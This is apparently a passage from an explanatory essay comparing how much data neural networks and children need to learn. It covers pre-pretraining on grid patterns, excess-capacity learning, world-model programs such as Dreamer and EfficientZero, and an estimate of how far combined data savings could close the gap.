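Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced one of these experiments and at first found a similar benefit. They then changed the size of the random numbers that initially represent each token. This improved the ordinary model so much that the grid patterns no longer made a difference.

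The patterns did help when a model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not when it had a billion. Even with 100 million tokens, using the same computation to reread real text worked better. Models also lost their skill at the patterns soon after they switched to text. These results weakly support the idea that a built-in ability to find patterns helps a learner with as little language as a child.

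| Method | Original text available | Data saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text four times | Varied | Nearly 4 times |
| Larger model with strong weight decay | 200 million tokens | 2.09 times |
| Ensemble of five such models | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times |
| Weighted copies from repeated cycles | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times (16 on questions) |
| Ensemble for further training in mathematics | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 times |
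| Synthetic related documents | 10 or 50 billion tokens | Probably less than 5 times |
| Grid patterns before text | 4 to 98 billion tokens | 1.3 to 1.6 times, or none with better starting weights |

### Learning by adding complexity

Large neural networks suggest that a learner may be able to memorise details and still generalise well, whereas psychologists have usually assumed that people generalise by forgetting most details and keeping the main pattern. As a network grows, its errors on new examples may rise when it becomes just large enough to memorise its training data, then fall again as it gets much larger. Researchers call this double descent.

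Marina Dubova and Sabina Sloman have proposed that people may learn in a similar way, which they call excess-capacity learning. The Santa Fe Institute's *Upending assumptions about learning, inspired by an AI phenomenon* (2026) illustrates the idea with someone who likes burgers but has a bad one. They remember the restaurant and the seemingly irrelevant fact that it was a Monday. But if a different chef works on Mondays, that detail will help them predict how good their next meal there will be.

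Dubova and Sloman point out that people often memorise redundant information and invent explanations more complex than they need. The brain may have room for this, since it has about 45,000 synapses for every second of a 70-year life. But their proposal is a framework for experiments, and they don't estimate how much data excess capacity would save.

Extra details can also mislead. After one bad burger, the diner could blame the day, the weather, the table or the restaurant, and most of those explanations would be wrong. A learner that keeps every detail needs a way to choose between the many patterns that fit. In Kim's experiments, strong weight decay seems to have provided this, since larger models got worse without it. Excess capacity therefore couldn't replace a good prior, because it would depend on one.

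*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* makes a bolder version of the same claim, but its author rates it "unlikely" to be right. The essay suggests training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, then testing them on arithmetic and small pictures. Nobody appears to have done this at that scale.

### Practising inside a world model

A learner that acts can use computation to save data in another way, by practising in its imagination. In the Dreamer programs, this works roughly as follows:

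1. The program collects records of what happened after each action. In *Minecraft*, a record might show a player hitting a tree and getting wood.
2. It trains a world model on these records. The model turns each picture into a short list of numbers, z, and learns to predict the next list and the reward from the current list and the chosen action.
3. Starting from a recorded moment, the program chooses an action, lets the world model predict the result, then chooses again. It continues for a fixed number of steps.
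4. It adds up the predicted rewards. A second network, called the critic, estimates the reward that would come after the imagined sequence ends.
5. It adjusts its rule for choosing actions so that sequences with high totals become more likely.

If the imagined sequence has n steps, its total is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(zₙ)

Each r is a predicted reward, V is the critic's estimate, and γ is again the discount factor. The critic lets the program learn from short sequences even when a reward is far away. Long sequences are risky because mistakes add up. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a sequence of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes.

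EfficientZero V2 also uses its world model when it chooses a real move. It considers a limited number of actions and spends more of its search on those that look best. Knoche gives these scores after two hours of play on each game:

| Atari game | EfficientZero V2 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *Crazy Climber* | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| *Asterix* | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| *Demon Attack* | 23,000 | 2,000 |
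| *Seaquest* | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| *Alien* | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| *Private Eye* | 100 | 70,000 |

The program does best when points come often and quick reactions matter. On nine of the 26 games, including *Frostbite*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Freeway*, people still beat every learning program in the comparison. Several of these games require a long series of moves before a reward, or exploration of a large maze. A world model can't predict a reward the program has never encountered, whereas a person may guess what a key or a door is for.

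The reduction in data is still large. In 2021 the original EfficientZero came close to DQN's performance with 500 times less play. Dreamer 4 did better in *Minecraft* than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. But Dreamer 4 found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its attempts, and the 2,500 hours of recordings it trained on amount to more than a year of full-time play.

Companies have since applied this approach to driving. Waymo's newer world model generates what a car's cameras and laser scanners would detect, and the company uses it to train on billions of simulated miles. Tesla trains in a world model based on video from its customers' cars. Waymo's driverless cars have also driven about 200 million real miles, and Tesla's supervised system has driven about 10 billion. A world model alone hasn't enabled either company's cars to learn to drive from a few dozen hours of practice.

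### Imagined games are still practice

Byrnes's objection about AlphaZero applies to these programs too, because imagined games are still practice. At ten minutes each, AlphaZero's 40 million games would take a person about 760 years. By Knoche's estimate, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive at the game in less than a year.

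Byrnes adds that people's imagined practice takes the place of some real experience, because someone who plays chess in their head or remembers an embarrassing moment isn't paying much attention to what is happening around them. A computer, by contrast, can run thousands of imagined games at once.

A commenter on Knoche's essay suggested that most human simulation might be unconscious and much faster than real life. Byrnes found this implausible. In rats, hippocampal replay can run about 20 times as fast as the original experience. At that speed, replaying 40 million ten-minute games without a break would still take 38 years.

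The same commenter made the stronger point that people can imagine in large steps. Someone planning a trip may think "take the train to the airport" without imagining every footstep. One such thought can replace thousands of small actions in a program that predicts the world moment by moment, so people could get more from slow imagination than the number of imagined games suggests. This would also differ from how EfficientZero and Dreamer use their world models, so it partly supports Byrnes's view that current programs are missing something.

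### If the gains multiplied

DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 330,000 times as much text as the 100 million words usually assigned to a child. To see how much of this larger models and better use of text could explain, suppose each gain multiplied the others. Infinite size would contribute a factor of 8.5, repeated cycles 16, synthetic documents 5 and grid patterns 1.6:

8.5 × 16 × 5 × 1.6 ≈ 1,100

That would leave a 300-fold gap between the child and the model. On a logarithmic scale, it would close about 55% of the original gap, or three of the five and a half factors of ten.

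But these gains overlap. The 16-fold saving already includes the effects of an oversized model, repeated reading, strong weight decay and an ensemble, so a separate factor for size would count part of it twice. The grid patterns may add nothing. The repeated cycles and synthetic documents alone would reduce the data needed by a factor of at most 80, which is about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale and leaves a factor of about 4,000. Even 80 may be too high, because both methods get more out of repeated text and nobody has combined them.

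If world models saved another factor of 100 to 500 in data, as they have in games, a gap of only about 8 to 40 times would remain. However, the figure of 500 comes from a comparison with DQN, a very inefficient learner, and it measures hours of play rather than words. A program playing *Minecraft* can simulate what happens when it hits a tree, but it is much less clear what a language model should simulate while reading a history book, or how it would find out that the simulation was wrong.

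The savings also don't show that a model can match a modern one with only as much text as a child gets. After 960 readings of 100 million tokens, Mandal's ensemble predicted text about as well as a standard model trained on 1.3 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 times as many tokens as that standard model.
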